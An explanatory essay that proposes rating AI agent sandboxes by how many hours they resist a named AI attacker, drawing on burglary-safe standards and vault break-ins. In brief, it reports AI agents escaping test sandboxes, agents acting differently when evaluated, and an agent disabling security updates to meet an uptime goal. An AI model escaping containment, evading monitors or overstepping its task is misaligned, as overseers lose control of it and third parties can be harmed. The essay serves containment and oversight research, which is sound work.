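# Rating AI containment by how long it resists a capable attacker

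## What would it mean to rate an AI sandbox in hours?

Burglary safes are rated in minutes. A safe labelled TL-30 has held for 30 minutes against two skilled testers with a defined set of tools. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while a tool is on the safe. An AI sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running software that its owners do not fully trust, could in principle be rated in a similar way. Its rating might be eight hours against twenty copies of a named AI model, each with a stated computing budget and no inside knowledge of the sandbox. Whoever runs the sandbox would then know roughly how long they have to notice an attack and stop it.

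### Agents and the things that confine them

The software in question is an AI agent. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works towards a goal by running programs, reading files, browsing the web and using the results to choose its next step, usually with nobody approving each one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the agency's American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, says that some agents can also create sub-agents. An agent is built around a large language model, a system trained to predict text, which reads and writes in tokens (short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word). Developers commonly cap how many tokens an agent may use in one attempt, and this token budget is a rough measure of the computing effort behind the attempt.

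Developers run agents they do not fully trust because the access that makes an agent dangerous also makes it useful. For example, an agent that cannot run code is not much help in fixing it. Developers have two reasons for distrust. Outsiders can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent may also do something unwanted on its own. The five countries' agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations, so good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence than it looks.

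The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, but developers who test what a model can do can't follow that advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, covers tests in which developers deliberately weaken or switch off a model's own safeguards to see its full hacking ability. The sandbox then has to contain the model when it is most dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment of this kind and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

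A container is the most lightweight of the common barriers. It gives a program its own view of files, processes and network, but the program still shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. A flaw in that kernel, or a careless setting, can expose the host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel, so code trying to escape must also defeat the software that imitates the computer. A microVM is a virtual machine with only the few parts it needs, which leaves less to attack. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest cloud providers typically use microVMs or comparable isolation, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary containers for speed and compatibility. It also notes that surveys have catalogued more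 than 200 weaknesses in container software. *Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (Daily AI in Testing Briefing, 2026), a newsletter item for software testers, says that shared-kernel containers are not enough for highly untrusted code.

Other measures surround the sandbox. A network filter limits which outside addresses the agent can reach, and a strict one blocks all but a short list. Even then, the agent might get out through a flaw in a service on the list. Limits on credentials, such as passwords and access keys, restrict what the agent can log in to. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, watches what the agent does and raises an alarm if needed. People with the authority and the means to shut the agent down should be on call to respond.

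### Delay, detection and response

Containers, virtual machines and filters delay an attack, monitors detect it, and on-call staff stop it using the switches they control. A few measures do more than one of these jobs. A short-lived credential, for example, limits the agent from the outset, and staff can also revoke it in response to an attack. But the jobs are distinct, and *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) includes all three in its definition. An AI sandbox must have explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring and intervention, and must preserve evidence of what happened. The paper also proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about a system can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. Under this rule, if the on-call rota is untested, a carefully measured barrier does not support the claim that somebody will stop an escape.

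A delay is useful only if someone acts before it ends. A safe door that resists a burglar for thirty minutes can protect the contents if the police arrive in twenty. If nobody hears the alarm, the theft still succeeds, half an hour later. Likewise, if a sandbox holds for six hours but its alarm goes to an inbox that nobody checks over the weekend, the sandbox only delays the escape.

This has already happened on a larger scale. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts that a team inside OpenAI saw a warning sign of the July breach in late May and did nothing about it until 4 or 5 July, about five weeks later. Better barriers might have prevented the breach altogether, but no barrier whose resistance is measured in hours would have held that long.

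By the same reasoning, a modest barrier can be good enough if the response is quick. Rating sandboxes in hours is appealing mostly because, unlike a score of "4 out of 5", a resistance time can be compared directly with the minutes or hours that detection and response take.

### Checklists and claims that nothing gets out

Buyers who want to compare sandboxes today mostly find checklists. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, is a good one. It scores 26 products on seven layers, including isolation, network, credentials and audit. Strength scores run from 0 to 4, where 0 means there is no control, 1 means the agent's program can ignore the control, and 4 means the thing to attack does not exist. E2B, a commercial sandbox service, gets a 4 for isolation because it runs on a microVM, but a 1 for credentials because the agent can freely read the secrets stored in the sandbox. Separate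 scores are useful because they show that a strong virtual machine with an open network and unprotected credentials, the most common setup according to the taxonomy, gives a false sense of security.

Still, the taxonomy bases the strength score on the type of mechanism, not on attacks against the product. One microVM product with a score of 4 could fall in ten minutes, while another with the same score could last ten weeks. The taxonomy also scores a combination of products by taking the better score at each layer, which assumes that joining them creates no new vulnerability.

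UL Solutions, whose corporate family is known for attacking safes with drills and saws, also certifies AI products. Its chief scientist, Robert Slone, explained in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that the company currently does this "entirely through document review", using papers in which customers describe how they built the system. He notes that a certificate covers one version and one use at one point in time, and does not mean the product is free of risk. The scheme covers AI products in general, with criteria that include fairness and transparency, so it should not be judged as a sandbox test. Still, the same corporate family tests safes with timed attacks and AI products with a checklist.

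*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) gets closer to hard evidence. It compares sandbox software by how much of it is open to attack, its record of known flaws, and how quickly its makers release fixes. These measurements probably predict resistance to some degree, but there is no obvious way to convert a count of past flaws into hours.

At the other extreme, some claim that a barrier does not break. VectorCertain's *An AI Escaped Its Sandbox, Emailed a Researcher* (April 2026) announced that the company's product had stopped 100% of escape attempts across 831 scenarios. Even if that figure is accurate, zero failures in 831 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3/831, or one in 277. Marchand and colleagues found that many of their own escape attempts cost about a dollar each. At that price, an attacker facing a barrier with a failure rate near the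 upper bound would expect to get through for less than $300. This calculation is generous to the vendor because it treats future attacks as random draws from the vendor's list, while a capable attacker will look for attacks that aren't on it.

Mathematical proof is a more serious way to support the same kind of claim. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review with a research agenda, lists automated verification as a useful component for bounded settings, but not for agents with an open-ended set of tools. A proof covers only the system as modelled, and attackers can exploit whatever the model leaves out. A timed rating assumes that the attacker will eventually get in and estimates how long that will take.

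### What the label would have to state

"Eight hours" by itself means nothing. Eight hours against whom?

The most developed answer to that question comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which in 2024 defined five security levels for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Each level is defined by the attackers a system can "likely thwart": amateurs at level 1, professionals making opportunistic attempts at level 2, crime syndicates and insiders at level 3, and top-priority operations by the most capable institutions in the world at level 5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the scheme to research know-how. The levels specify the attacker with some care but not how long a system must resist, and a timed rating needs both.

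For an AI attacker, the description has to cover the model, the number of copies, the tools, the token budget and what the agent knows at the start. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that larger token budgets can significantly raise the rate of successful escapes. Naming the model is not quite enough, because an attacker can improve on the model as sold. *AI Code Sandboxes* cites work that improved a hacking agent's score on a standard set of exercises by more than 40%, using eight hours on a single type of AI chip and at most $36 of computing. A rating against the original model would be little guide to how long the sandbox would resist the improved one.

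Attackers also improve, so a rating would need a date and might not stay valid for long. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Axios that developers can harden their sandboxes, but "your agents are going to be much more capable in six months" (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). Cotra concludes that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if developers do nothing else, and that they need to produce models without the motive to cheat. This is an argument against relying on barriers alone, but measuring them can still be useful.

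A rating would also depend on the conditions of the test. A rating for a sandbox with current patches and tight settings would not apply to the same product set up in a hurry. It would also matter whether monitors were running, since an agent that has to avoid detection will probably need longer than one that doesn't. Safe ratings have similar limits. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) has classes in which the testers attack only the door and front face.

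The label must also define failure. A safe fails if the attacker opens the door or makes a hole of at least six square inches, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. For a sandbox, failure could mean that the attacker reads one file on the host machine, reaches the open internet, obtains a working credential or copies something valuable out. The same sandbox might hold for days under one definition and for minutes under another.

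Last, the number could be a minimum or an average. Suppose testers attack a sandbox ten times, and nine attacks take ten hours each while one takes twenty minutes. The average is just over nine hours, but the minimum is twenty minutes. Someone who plans an on-call rota around the average would badly overestimate the time available to respond in one attack out of ten, and more often against an attacker who can start many attempts at once and needs only the fastest to succeed.

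### Has anyone published such a scheme?

No existing scheme appears to rate AI containment by how long it holds against a stated attacker. Searches of the web, news and research preprints up to early December 2026 found none, though this is only modest evidence, particularly because interest in the subject is so recent. *The AI escape is a red herring* (Whiteley, 2026), an opinion piece on scoring agent sandboxes, appeared only in October, and its headline includes the complaint that "we can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one". Better evidence is that researchers are still asking for something like it. The first item on the research agenda in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (July 2026) is a containment claim that states the tools, privileges, network access and threat model, together with "a measured or justified escape bound".

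Related schemes grade things other than resistance time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how deep and continuous an audit is, regardless of how strong the barriers are. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a September 2026 test in which none of four sandboxes blocked all six types of attack. The test attacked real products, which makes it better than a checklist, but its headline result is a count of what got through. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found six papers on escape and adversarial benchmarks, and lists their measure as the break-out rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

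Of those six, SandboxEscapeBench is the closest to a timed test. Marchand and colleagues built the benchmark at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, and it specifies much of what a label would need. The attacker is an agent that can already run commands inside a container and has the explicit goal of getting out. The sandbox fails if the agent reads a particular file on the host. Each attempt in the original runs had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and the researchers later gave newer models 100 million. Experts graded the 18 tasks by how long a security professional with relevant experience would need, and put the easier ones at under 30 minutes.

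Those minutes are estimates for a human, however, and the result for the AI is a success rate within a budget. The benchmark doesn't measure detection or response, because no monitor is running and the agent has no need for stealth. The researchers also deliberately put a known weakness into every sandbox, because they wanted to measure the models' capability rather than the sandboxes' strength.

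## How is a safe tested, and what does its rating promise?

Safe testers reverse Marchand and colleagues' approach by keeping the attacker much the same from one safe to the next, so that differences in the results come from the safes. In the United States they follow UL 687, ULSE's standard for burglary-resistant safes with combination locks. ULSE charges for the full text, so most public accounts of the procedure come from dealers, who agree on the main steps.

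### A UL 687 test, step by step

The two testers have the manufacturer's drawings and engineering specifications, according to American Security Safes, and Safe and Vault Store adds that they can take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works. With this information, which few burglars have, they can locate the lock, bolts and hardened plates and plan the quickest way past them before the timed attack starts.

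The testers' tools depend on the class of safe. For the 15-minute class (TL-15), Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* lists common hand tools, drills, punches, hammers and pressure devices. For the 30-minute class (TL-30), the testers also get abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. A TL-30 safe therefore has to last twice as long as a TL-15 safe and withstand a wider range of tools.

The clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe, so the testers lose no working time when they change a drill bit, rest or discuss what to do next. The trade calls the minutes that count net working time. If the tools were on the safe for two thirds of an attack, thirty minutes of net working time would take forty-five minutes by an ordinary clock. Time spent studying the drawings doesn't count either, so the rating measures how long a planned attack takes to carry out, not how long it took to devise.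 That omission is tolerable for a steel box but much more serious for software, because an attacker may need days to find a flaw and seconds to use it.

Testers who don't open the door can still defeat the safe by making a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. A round hole of that size is about 2¾ inches across, and American Security Safes says most people would struggle to get a hand through it. A safe can therefore fail the test slightly before a burglar could empty it.

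A safe passes if it holds until the time runs out, so the label gives a minimum time, not how long the safe would have lasted. Two safes could both carry a TL-15 label even if one would have given way after sixteen minutes and the other after two hours.

A TL-15 rating combines a timed attack test with a set of construction rules. Testers attack only the door and front face, and the rules cover the rest of the safe. Safe and Vault Store lists body walls equivalent to at least one inch of steel of a stated strength, joined by continuous welds, with at most one quarter-inch hole for wires. According to Security Safe Store, the safe must also weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it. These rules are sensible, since a burglar who can carry the safe away has more time to open it.

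### Reading the label

The letters in a UL 687 class give the means of attack and the number gives the minutes. TL stands for tools, TR for torches (cutting torches, which melt through metal) and TX for explosives. "X6" means that the whole body has to resist attack, not just the door and front face. ULSE lists these classes, along with a separate one for deposit safes:

| Means of attack | Door and front face only | Door and body |
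|---|---|---|
| Tools | TL-15, TL-30 | TL-15X6, TL-30X6 |
| Tools and torches | TRTL-30 | TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 |
| Tools, torches and explosives | none | TXTL-60X6 |

The "6" in TL-30X6 means that the safe must resist for thirty minutes on each of its six sides, according to Safe and Vault Store. A burglar needs to get through only one side, so this amounts to thirty minutes of protection rather than three hours. The suffix does give a buyer assurance that the back of the safe is not a much easier way in than the front. This matters most for a safe that stands in the open, and one set into a concrete wall may not need it.

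A buyer can't compare safes by the minutes on their labels alone. TRTL-15X6 is a 15-minute rating and TL-30 is a 30-minute one, but testers for TRTL-15X6 can use torches and attack from any side. Which safe is better depends on whether the likely burglar has a torch and whether he can reach the back.

UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a scheme for gun safes under a different standard, UL 1037, in which a buyer learns even less from the number of minutes. At level one, a single technician attacks for five minutes with common hand tools. At level two, two technicians have ten minutes and more aggressive tools, including carbide drills, to make a six-square-inch opening. Level three also lasts ten minutes, but the technicians use the most advanced tools, and a two-square-inch opening is enough for the safe to fail.

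### The European method: points instead of minutes

*Secure storage units* (2012), published by the European standards body CEN as EN 1143-1, converts an attack into points called resistance units. One unit is the resistance from one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0. Every tool on the standard's list has a coefficient above 1, so a minute of use always counts for more than one unit.

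Each tool belongs to a category, which sets its coefficient in units per minute. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which reprints the 2012 text in full, gives coefficients of 5 for category A, 7.5 for B, 10 for C and 15 for D. Category S, with a coefficient of 35, applies only to strongrooms and their doors. CEN explains that the coefficient represents noise, smoke, fumes and other effects that make a burglar more likely to be detected. A safe therefore earns more credit for resisting a loud machine for ten minutes than for resisting a screwdriver for the same time.

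The basic value is a fixed amount added for bringing the tool at all. It reflects how hard the tool is to obtain, get to the site and operate there, and how much knowledge it takes to use well. A small screwdriver has a basic value of 0 and a large electric building hammer has 25. A small tool made specially for the attack has 18 or 28, depending on its size and power. Unlike the American method, the European one thus gives the safe some credit for the trouble an attacker must take before the attack begins.

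The formula for each attack is:

**V = (T × c) + B**

V is the resistance value in units, rounded up to a whole number. T is the total operating time in minutes, c is the highest coefficient among the tools used, and B is the sum of those tools' basic values. One minute with a powerful tool therefore increases the number of units that every other minute in the same attack adds.

Suppose that the testers attack a safe door with a building hammer and a long crowbar. The hammer is in category C, so its coefficient is 10, and its basic value is 25. The crowbar has a basic value of 7. The hammer is on the door for ten minutes and the crowbar for two before the testers get through. (These times are invented, but the other numbers come from the standard.) The resistance value is:

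**V = (10 + 2) × 10 + (25 + 7) = 152**

Strictly, the chisel in the hammer would add a few more units, but they wouldn't change the grade. To find the grade, the laboratory compares the lowest values it has obtained with two thresholds, one for partial access and one for complete access. For ordinary safes, CEN sets them as follows:

| Grade | Partial access (units) | Complete access (units) |
|---|---|---|
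| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| I | 30 | 50 |
| II | 50 | 80 |
| III | 80 | 120 |
| IV | 120 | 180 |
| V | 180 | 270 |
| VI | 270 | 400 |
| VII | 400 | 600 |
| VIII | 550 | 825 |
| IX | 700 | 1,050 |
| X | 900 | 1,350 |

Partial access means a hole big enough for a rigid test block to pass through. The blocks come in three shapes, and the round one is 125 mm across. A hole that size has an area of about 19 square inches, three times the American limit, and a burglar could reach through it. Complete access means a hole that admits a much larger block, the round one being 350 mm across, or a door that is off or open at least 300 mm wide over most of its height. If the 152 units in the example were for partial access, the safe would meet that threshold for grade IV but not for grade V. It would get grade IV only if every other attempt at partial access scored at least 120 units and complete access took at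 least 180.

CEN's testers also study the drawings and the safe before they start, and may make exploratory attacks. They then choose the tools and plan they think will give the lowest resistance value. This isn't always the fastest plan, because a quick attack with a high-scoring tool can give a higher value than a slow one with a low-scoring tool. The team has a leader, a timekeeper and operatives who carry out the attack, and no more than two people may work on the safe at once. Each attack must be on an area that earlier attacks haven't weakened. Optional features that might raise the score, such as a time lock, must be disabled, and any that might lower it must be present.

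The timing is a little stricter than in the American accounts. The clock runs while a tool is touching the safe. It keeps running during brief breaks in contact that the attack can't avoid, such as lifting a hammer to change its angle, and while the testers pull out a stuck tool. It doesn't run while they move a tool stand, clear debris or inspect the damage with the leader's permission. When a tester swings a hammer with both hands, the team counts the blows and adds one to four seconds for each, so a slow or tired tester doesn't make the safe look stronger.

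A safe can also be tested against explosives to earn the optional suffix EX. The laboratory sets off a charge inside the safe and then measures how many units of resistance are left. A grade V safe must provide 180 units of resistance to partial access when intact, but only 14 after the explosion. The suffix therefore guarantees only a little further resistance after a blast.

### Which is better, minutes or points?

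Rating a safe in units rather than minutes accounts for the greater risk a burglar runs while making noise, but units are harder to use. The grade IV threshold of 120 units guarantees 9.5 minutes against the building hammer alone, which has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25, since (120 − 25) ÷ 10 = 9.5. Against a small hand tool with a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 0, it guarantees 24 minutes. Anyone who wants to know whether the police will arrive in time first has to assume which tools the burglar will bring.

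The coefficient also creates a risk of double counting, because it already includes an allowance for the chance that noise or smoke will give the burglar away. A security planner who treats the units as a pure measure of delay, and then separately estimates how quickly somebody will hear the noise, credits the safe twice for the same noise. A rating for AI containment that gave extra credit whenever an attack was easy to spot would have the same problem. Plain minutes against a stated attacker are a cruder way to rank safes, but they are easier to compare with detection and response times.

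### Separate times for attacks that nobody notices

UL 687 and EN 1143-1 mainly test resistance to attacks that leave obvious damage, such as cutting with a power saw, rather than stealthy ones. EN 1143-1 bars testers from picking or manipulating the lock without damaging it. Instead, it requires each safe to have locks of a given class under a separate standard, EN 1300. A grade II safe needs one class A lock, for example, and a grade VI safe needs two class C locks. The attack test that sets a safe's grade therefore leaves out these methods of opening the lock, and this gap has mattered in practice.

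The US government has more reason to worry about stealth, because much of what it locks up is information. GSA (2026), in its purchasing guide for government security containers, gives up to three times for a single product. (GSA is the General Services Administration, the agency through which federal departments must buy these containers.)

| Container | Forced entry | Covert entry | Surreptitious entry |
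|---|---|---|---|
| Class 5 | 10 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes | 20 man-hours |
| Class 5-W, for weapons | 10 man-minutes | no time given | no time given |
| Class 6 | no requirement | 30 man-minutes | 20 man-hours |

GSA's *Locks, Combination* (1997), an earlier edition of the government's lock specification, defines covert and surreptitious entry by who could detect the entry afterwards. Covert entry leaves evidence that a user wouldn't notice in normal use but a qualified inspector would find. After surreptitious entry, even the inspector would find nothing. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that forced entry leaves obvious evidence. Blaze points out that the stealthier methods may also involve force, so the name is slightly misleading.

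A class 5 container has to resist an undetectable attack for 120 times as long as a forced one, because a forced attack leaves damage that alerts the owner, who can then limit the harm. A burglar who wants cash doesn't much care if the owner finds a ruined safe in the morning, but a spy who wants a codebook cares a great deal, because the owner will change the codes. Blaze writes that for confidential material, prompt discovery of a successful attack can be almost as important as preventing it.

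The stealthy attacker can also have more time. Blaze notes that many attacks on locks can be spread over several sessions. A person with access to an office at night could work on a dial for two hours, leave, and return the next evening. Someone who has cut halfway through a door can't do that without the owner noticing. Twenty man-hours of resistance is therefore less protection than it seems, since an attacker might need only two hours a night for ten nights.

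The other two rows fit this reasoning. GSA approves class 6 containers for Top Secret papers although they have no forced-entry requirement. The weapons containers have only a forced-entry time, presumably because a stolen rifle is dangerous whether or not anyone knows it is missing. These requirements reflect different judgements about which loss matters, which a single number would not show. The labels also list the times separately. For example, the label GSA prescribes for a class 6-S cabinet, the version for ships, gives both stealth times and states that there is no forced-entry requirement.

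An AI sandbox could need the same separation. An agent that crashes its virtual machine to escape may trigger an alarm within seconds, while one that copies a credential and leaves the logs looking normal might not trigger any. Even if a sandbox resists the first attack for only an hour and the second for a day, the second may be more worrying because it could go unnoticed.

### How the government tests its locks

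The surreptitious time depends largely on the lock, which has its own specification, FF-L-2740. According to the DoD Lock Program's *SFN Issue 27*, GSA wrote the first edition in 1989 because of the threat of robots that dial combinations automatically. Blaze describes robotic dialers on sale that could search most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend. These machines make practical a method that is hopeless for a person, without needing skill or finding a new flaw. That is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone rating barriers against AI agents.

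GSA's *Locks, Combination, Electromechanical* (2011) requires a lock to resist three kinds of surreptitious attack for 20 man-hours each: manipulation of the dial, radiological analysis (looking inside with radiation), and analysis of sounds or other signals the lock gives off. The lock must also resist covert entry for 30 man-minutes.

Under the 1997 edition, the manufacturer gives the testers twenty sample locks, full drawings, circuit diagrams and the source code of any software. The testers may use automatic dialling devices, and computers to sharpen the signals they pick up, but their tools for any one test can't weigh more than 70 kg. In the covert test, they can reach only the dial and its spindle. The manufacturer pays for the tests but can't watch them. Of the schemes here, this is the closest to what a demanding test of an AI sandbox might look like, because it assumes that the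 attacker has read the source code.

### Doors, walls and vaults

Other standards apply the same idea to parts of buildings. ASTM F3038, published by the American standards organisation ASTM, covers forced-entry-resistant components such as windows and doors. Its procedure measures how long people need to make an opening that a test shape can pass through. ASTM says the procedures do not establish the "absolute prevention" of forced entry. UL 608 covers vault doors and the panels that make up vault walls. It rates them by how long they withstand mechanical tools, electric tools, cutting torches or a combination, according to the scope reproduced in a vendor's summary, Lastingsafe's *Vault doors/Modular Vaults/Lock UL Standards* (2019).

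LPS 1175, from Britain's Loss Prevention Certification Board, covers products such as doors, shutters, fences and enclosures. Its current labels combine a letter for the attackers' resources with a number for the minutes of resistance, so C5 means five minutes against threat level C. The same product can have different ratings against different levels, say ten minutes against light tools and three against heavy ones. This format is probably the neatest model for a sandbox label, since it shows the threat level and the time separately.

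### What insurers do with a rating

A safe's rating lets an insurer decide how much money the safe may hold without examining the steel. Standards Malaysia's annex reproduces a British scale that links EN 1143-1 grades to recommended sums. The annex omits the scale of the figures, but they are evidently in thousands of euros: 9 for grade 0, 15 for grade I, 26 for grade II, 51 for grade III, 88 for grade IV, 146 for grade V and 219 for grade VI. According to the annex, international banks and high-end jewellers generally need grade V. The figures are only a benchmark, and the owner still has to agree the value with the insurer.

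The recommended sum rises faster than the resistance. Between grade 0 and grade VI, the partial-access threshold increases by a factor of nine and the sum by a factor of about twenty-four. The annex doesn't explain this, but insurers may expect the owners of better safes to have better alarms. CEN requires ordinary safes of grade III and higher to have a hole for an alarm cable or a preparation for connecting one later, so the standard at least provides for alarms from that grade up. If that is the reason, the sum reflects the alarm as well as the safe.

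Insurers rate some safes by their construction alone, without a timed attack. *Safe Burglary Ratings Explained*, a locksmith's guide, describes two such classes used by the American insurance industry, B and C. A class C safe has a steel door at least one inch thick and a body at least half an inch thick, and a class B safe has thinner steel. These classes are equivalent to the sandbox checklists. They are still used alongside timed ratings for cheaper safes, where a full test may not be worth the cost.

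### A minimum, but only under the test conditions

BSI's *Secure storage units* (2019), the British edition of the current EN 1143-1, warns that a real burglary will probably take much longer than the test did, so a rating doesn't predict how long a burglary will take. The testers know the design, have the right tools ready and don't have to watch for the police. Blaze notes that a government container with a forced-entry rating of zero minutes may still take an hour or more to open in the field.

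Blaze regards ratings as guidelines, intended mainly for comparing one safe with another. He argues that they work as approximate lower limits on break-in time only if attack methods don't improve, because a tool or technique that the testers didn't know could cut the time substantially. A rating is therefore not a lower limit in the sense that computer security uses. Nor is it a useful upper limit, because the test conditions are so generous to the attacker. BSI adds that the results, and how well a second test would repeat them, depend on the testing team's skill.

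The evidence behind a grade can also be thin. For a free-standing safe, CEN's programme requires at least one attack for partial access and one for complete access, with more if some part of the safe looks weaker. Two attacks are too few to prove a minimum statistically. The method works as well as it does because, as Blaze says, the materials and mechanical designs of safes have well-understood physical properties. If a drill takes twenty minutes to get through a plate, it will take about twenty minutes to get through an identical one. Software isn't predictable in this way, so we could infer very little about a third attack on a sandbox from the first two.

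A safe's rating means only that a team with a particular level of skill, tools and knowledge did not get into a sample of that design in less than the stated time. The result applies to other safes only if the factory builds them like the sample, and it holds in later years only if attackers don't acquire better skills, tools or knowledge.

The standards bodies handle new attack methods differently. When CEN revised EN 1143-1 in 2019, it added a test with a new list of tools, and a safe tested with them carries the suffix T2 after its grade. A safe can still have a grade without this test, so a buyer has to know what the missing suffix means. GSA is stricter with its locks. Under the 2011 specification, the government keeps attacking locks for as long as they are approved, and if anybody develops an entry technique that affects a lock's integrity, GSA disqualifies the lock and takes it off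 the approved list.

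## Why have rated safes been opened sooner than their rating?

In the best-documented cases, people got into a safe or vault by opening the lock, going through a wall, or using a tool the designers had not planned for, rather than by cutting faster than a test team would have. Only the SecuRam case below strictly concerns a certified product that failed far sooner than a buyer would expect. The accounts of the other break-ins include no timed rating, but they show how an accurate rating could still be of little use to the owner.

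### The lock gives way while the steel holds

The minutes on a safe's label matter only if the attacker has to cut the steel. In August 2023, the FBI presented a search warrant to Liberty Safe, an American maker of gun safes, and the company handed over the code to the safe of a customer charged over the US Capitol riot (*Liberty Safe Facing Backlash Over Giving Override Code to FBI*, Locksmith Ledger, 2023).

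Liberty kept the code so it could help owners whose locks malfunction or who forget their combinations. An owner with the right documents and the serial number can ask the manufacturer for help. Locksmith Ledger says that most makers of safes or safe locks keep such codes on record, and Liberty Safe's *Government and Law Enforcement Customer Information Policy* says the same of most gun-safe companies.

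The FBI had a warrant and nothing malfunctioned, but a thief who bribed an employee or impersonated the owner could have opened the safe just as quickly, however thick its door. Liberty now encrypts the codes, limits and tracks staff access to them, and deletes a code if the owner asks, though it then can't help if that owner is locked out. The safe's resistance therefore depends partly on office procedures, which the rating tests don't cover. An AI sandbox has the same weakness if its provider keeps a support login.

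The Liberty case led two security researchers, Mark Omo and James Rowley, to look at electronic safe locks more closely. In *Cash, Drugs, and Guns*, a 2025 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, they reported opening UL-certified high-security locks from SecuRam's ProLogic range in seconds. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Hacking Electronic Safes*, quotes a WIRED article on their two techniques. The more widespread weakness was in a feature meant to let locksmiths in, and exploiting it took no special hardware. Omo told WIRED that this technique seemed to work on almost any ProLogic lock.

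Grunwald reports in *Safe locks from SecuRam* that these locks were approved for safes that hold money, medicines and guns, and that they are also used in Europe. A safe with such a lock might resist power saws for thirty minutes but a person at the keypad for less than one minute. The steel's rating could still be correct. The European standard leaves the lock to a separate standard, so a safe can be insecure even when both certificates look sound.

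The SecuRam flaw also differs from a weakness in steel in how many safes one discovery exposes. Once Omo and Rowley had worked out their technique, anyone who knew it could open any lock with the same flaw, whereas cutting open one safe door doesn't make the next one easier to cut.

*Unsafe Safes* (Schneier, 2012) quotes an article on gun safes whose makers had added codes and fingerprint readers to weak mechanisms: "Electrons do not open doors; mechanical components do." An attacker who can move the bolt directly does not need to defeat the electronics.

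Mechanical locks can be the weak point too. Blaze found in 2004 that the vast majority of commercial safes had either unrated locks or locks from UL's Group 2, which offers only "moderate" resistance to an expert manipulating the dial. Group 1 locks should resist an expert for at least twenty hours, but they came mostly on high-end safes. A practised person could therefore open some formidable-looking safes without leaving a trace.

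Blaze also showed that a lock can have far fewer distinct combinations than its rating suggests. UL required Group 2 locks to have at least a million combinations. But a lock also accepts numbers close to the right ones, so a three-number lock with the loosest tolerance UL allowed has only about 51,200 combinations that are effectively different. If the owner follows one large manufacturer's advice on choosing a "good" combination, 22,330 remain, or about 2% of the million.

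### A strong door in a weaker wall

Blaze notes that makers more often armour one side of a safe, usually the door, than all six. When a safe is set into a wall or floor, the maker assumes that the building will protect the other sides. Whether the other sides are protected also matters for vaults, as a gang showed over the Easter weekend of 2015 at a safe deposit company in Hatton Garden, London's jewellery district.

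The Hatton Garden gang left alone the vault's door, which the judge called "formidable" (Kinch, 2016, *Sentencing remarks of HHJ Kinch*). They reached the basement through a disused lift shaft and cut through the vault's concrete wall with a diamond-tipped drill (BBC, *Hatton Garden raid 'was doomed to fail'*). They broke into 73 deposit boxes and took property that the judge estimated was worth just under £14 million.

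The vault's wall was slightly thicker than recommended when it was built. *Hatton Gardens programme*, a discussion on a forum for collectors of antique locks, dates the vault to about 1954 and gives the wall as 20 inches of reinforced concrete. (An early press report of two metres was probably wrong.) The recommended thickness at the time was 18 inches for a vault with a 3½-inch door. Sixty years later, the wall was still easier to get through than the door. The discussion also quotes old advice to build the wall stronger than the door requires, because attacks develop and it is easier to replace a door than to strengthen a wall.

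The gang damaged the alarm but failed to silence it. At 12.21am on Good Friday, the monitoring company called the Metropolitan Police, who graded the call as needing no response (Allen (2015), in *MPS admits it did not respond to Hatton Garden intruder alarm*). A guard reached the building at 1.15am, found the outer doors secure and went home while the gang worked below. HuffPost UK's *Hatton Garden Guard Arrived At Site During Heist To Check Safe Deposit* reports that company policy was not to go in without the police, and that one of the owner's sons remembered an earlier alarm set off by "an insect or similar". A police commander later conceded that officers probably should have attended, but said that they, like the guard, would have seen only a building that looked secure (Allen (2015), in *'Systems failure' in Hatton Garden raid*). Staff didn't find the hole until Tuesday, so nobody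 had used whatever delay the wall provided to stop the gang.

Thieves did much the same in the German city of Gelsenkirchen in December 2025. They bored a hole 40 cm wide into the strongroom of a savings bank, according to *The spectacular multimillion-euro heist nobody noticed*. This time, police and twenty firefighters did respond when a fire alarm went off just after six on Saturday morning. They were there by 6.15 but found no sign of damage. A second fire alarm led them to the hole early on Monday. By then the thieves had taken property worth tens of millions of euros, WTOP's *Thieves drill into a German bank vault and steal tens of millions* (2025) reports.

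Customers have sued the bank, some for as much as €390,000. In July 2026, the court paused the first cases to get an expert report on how well the bank had protected the boxes (n-tv's *Prozesse um Sparkassen-Einbruch mit Millionenbeute vorerst ausgesetzt* (2026)). A rating that covered the wall as well as the door would have given customers some of this information before they rented a box.

### Old tests and new tools

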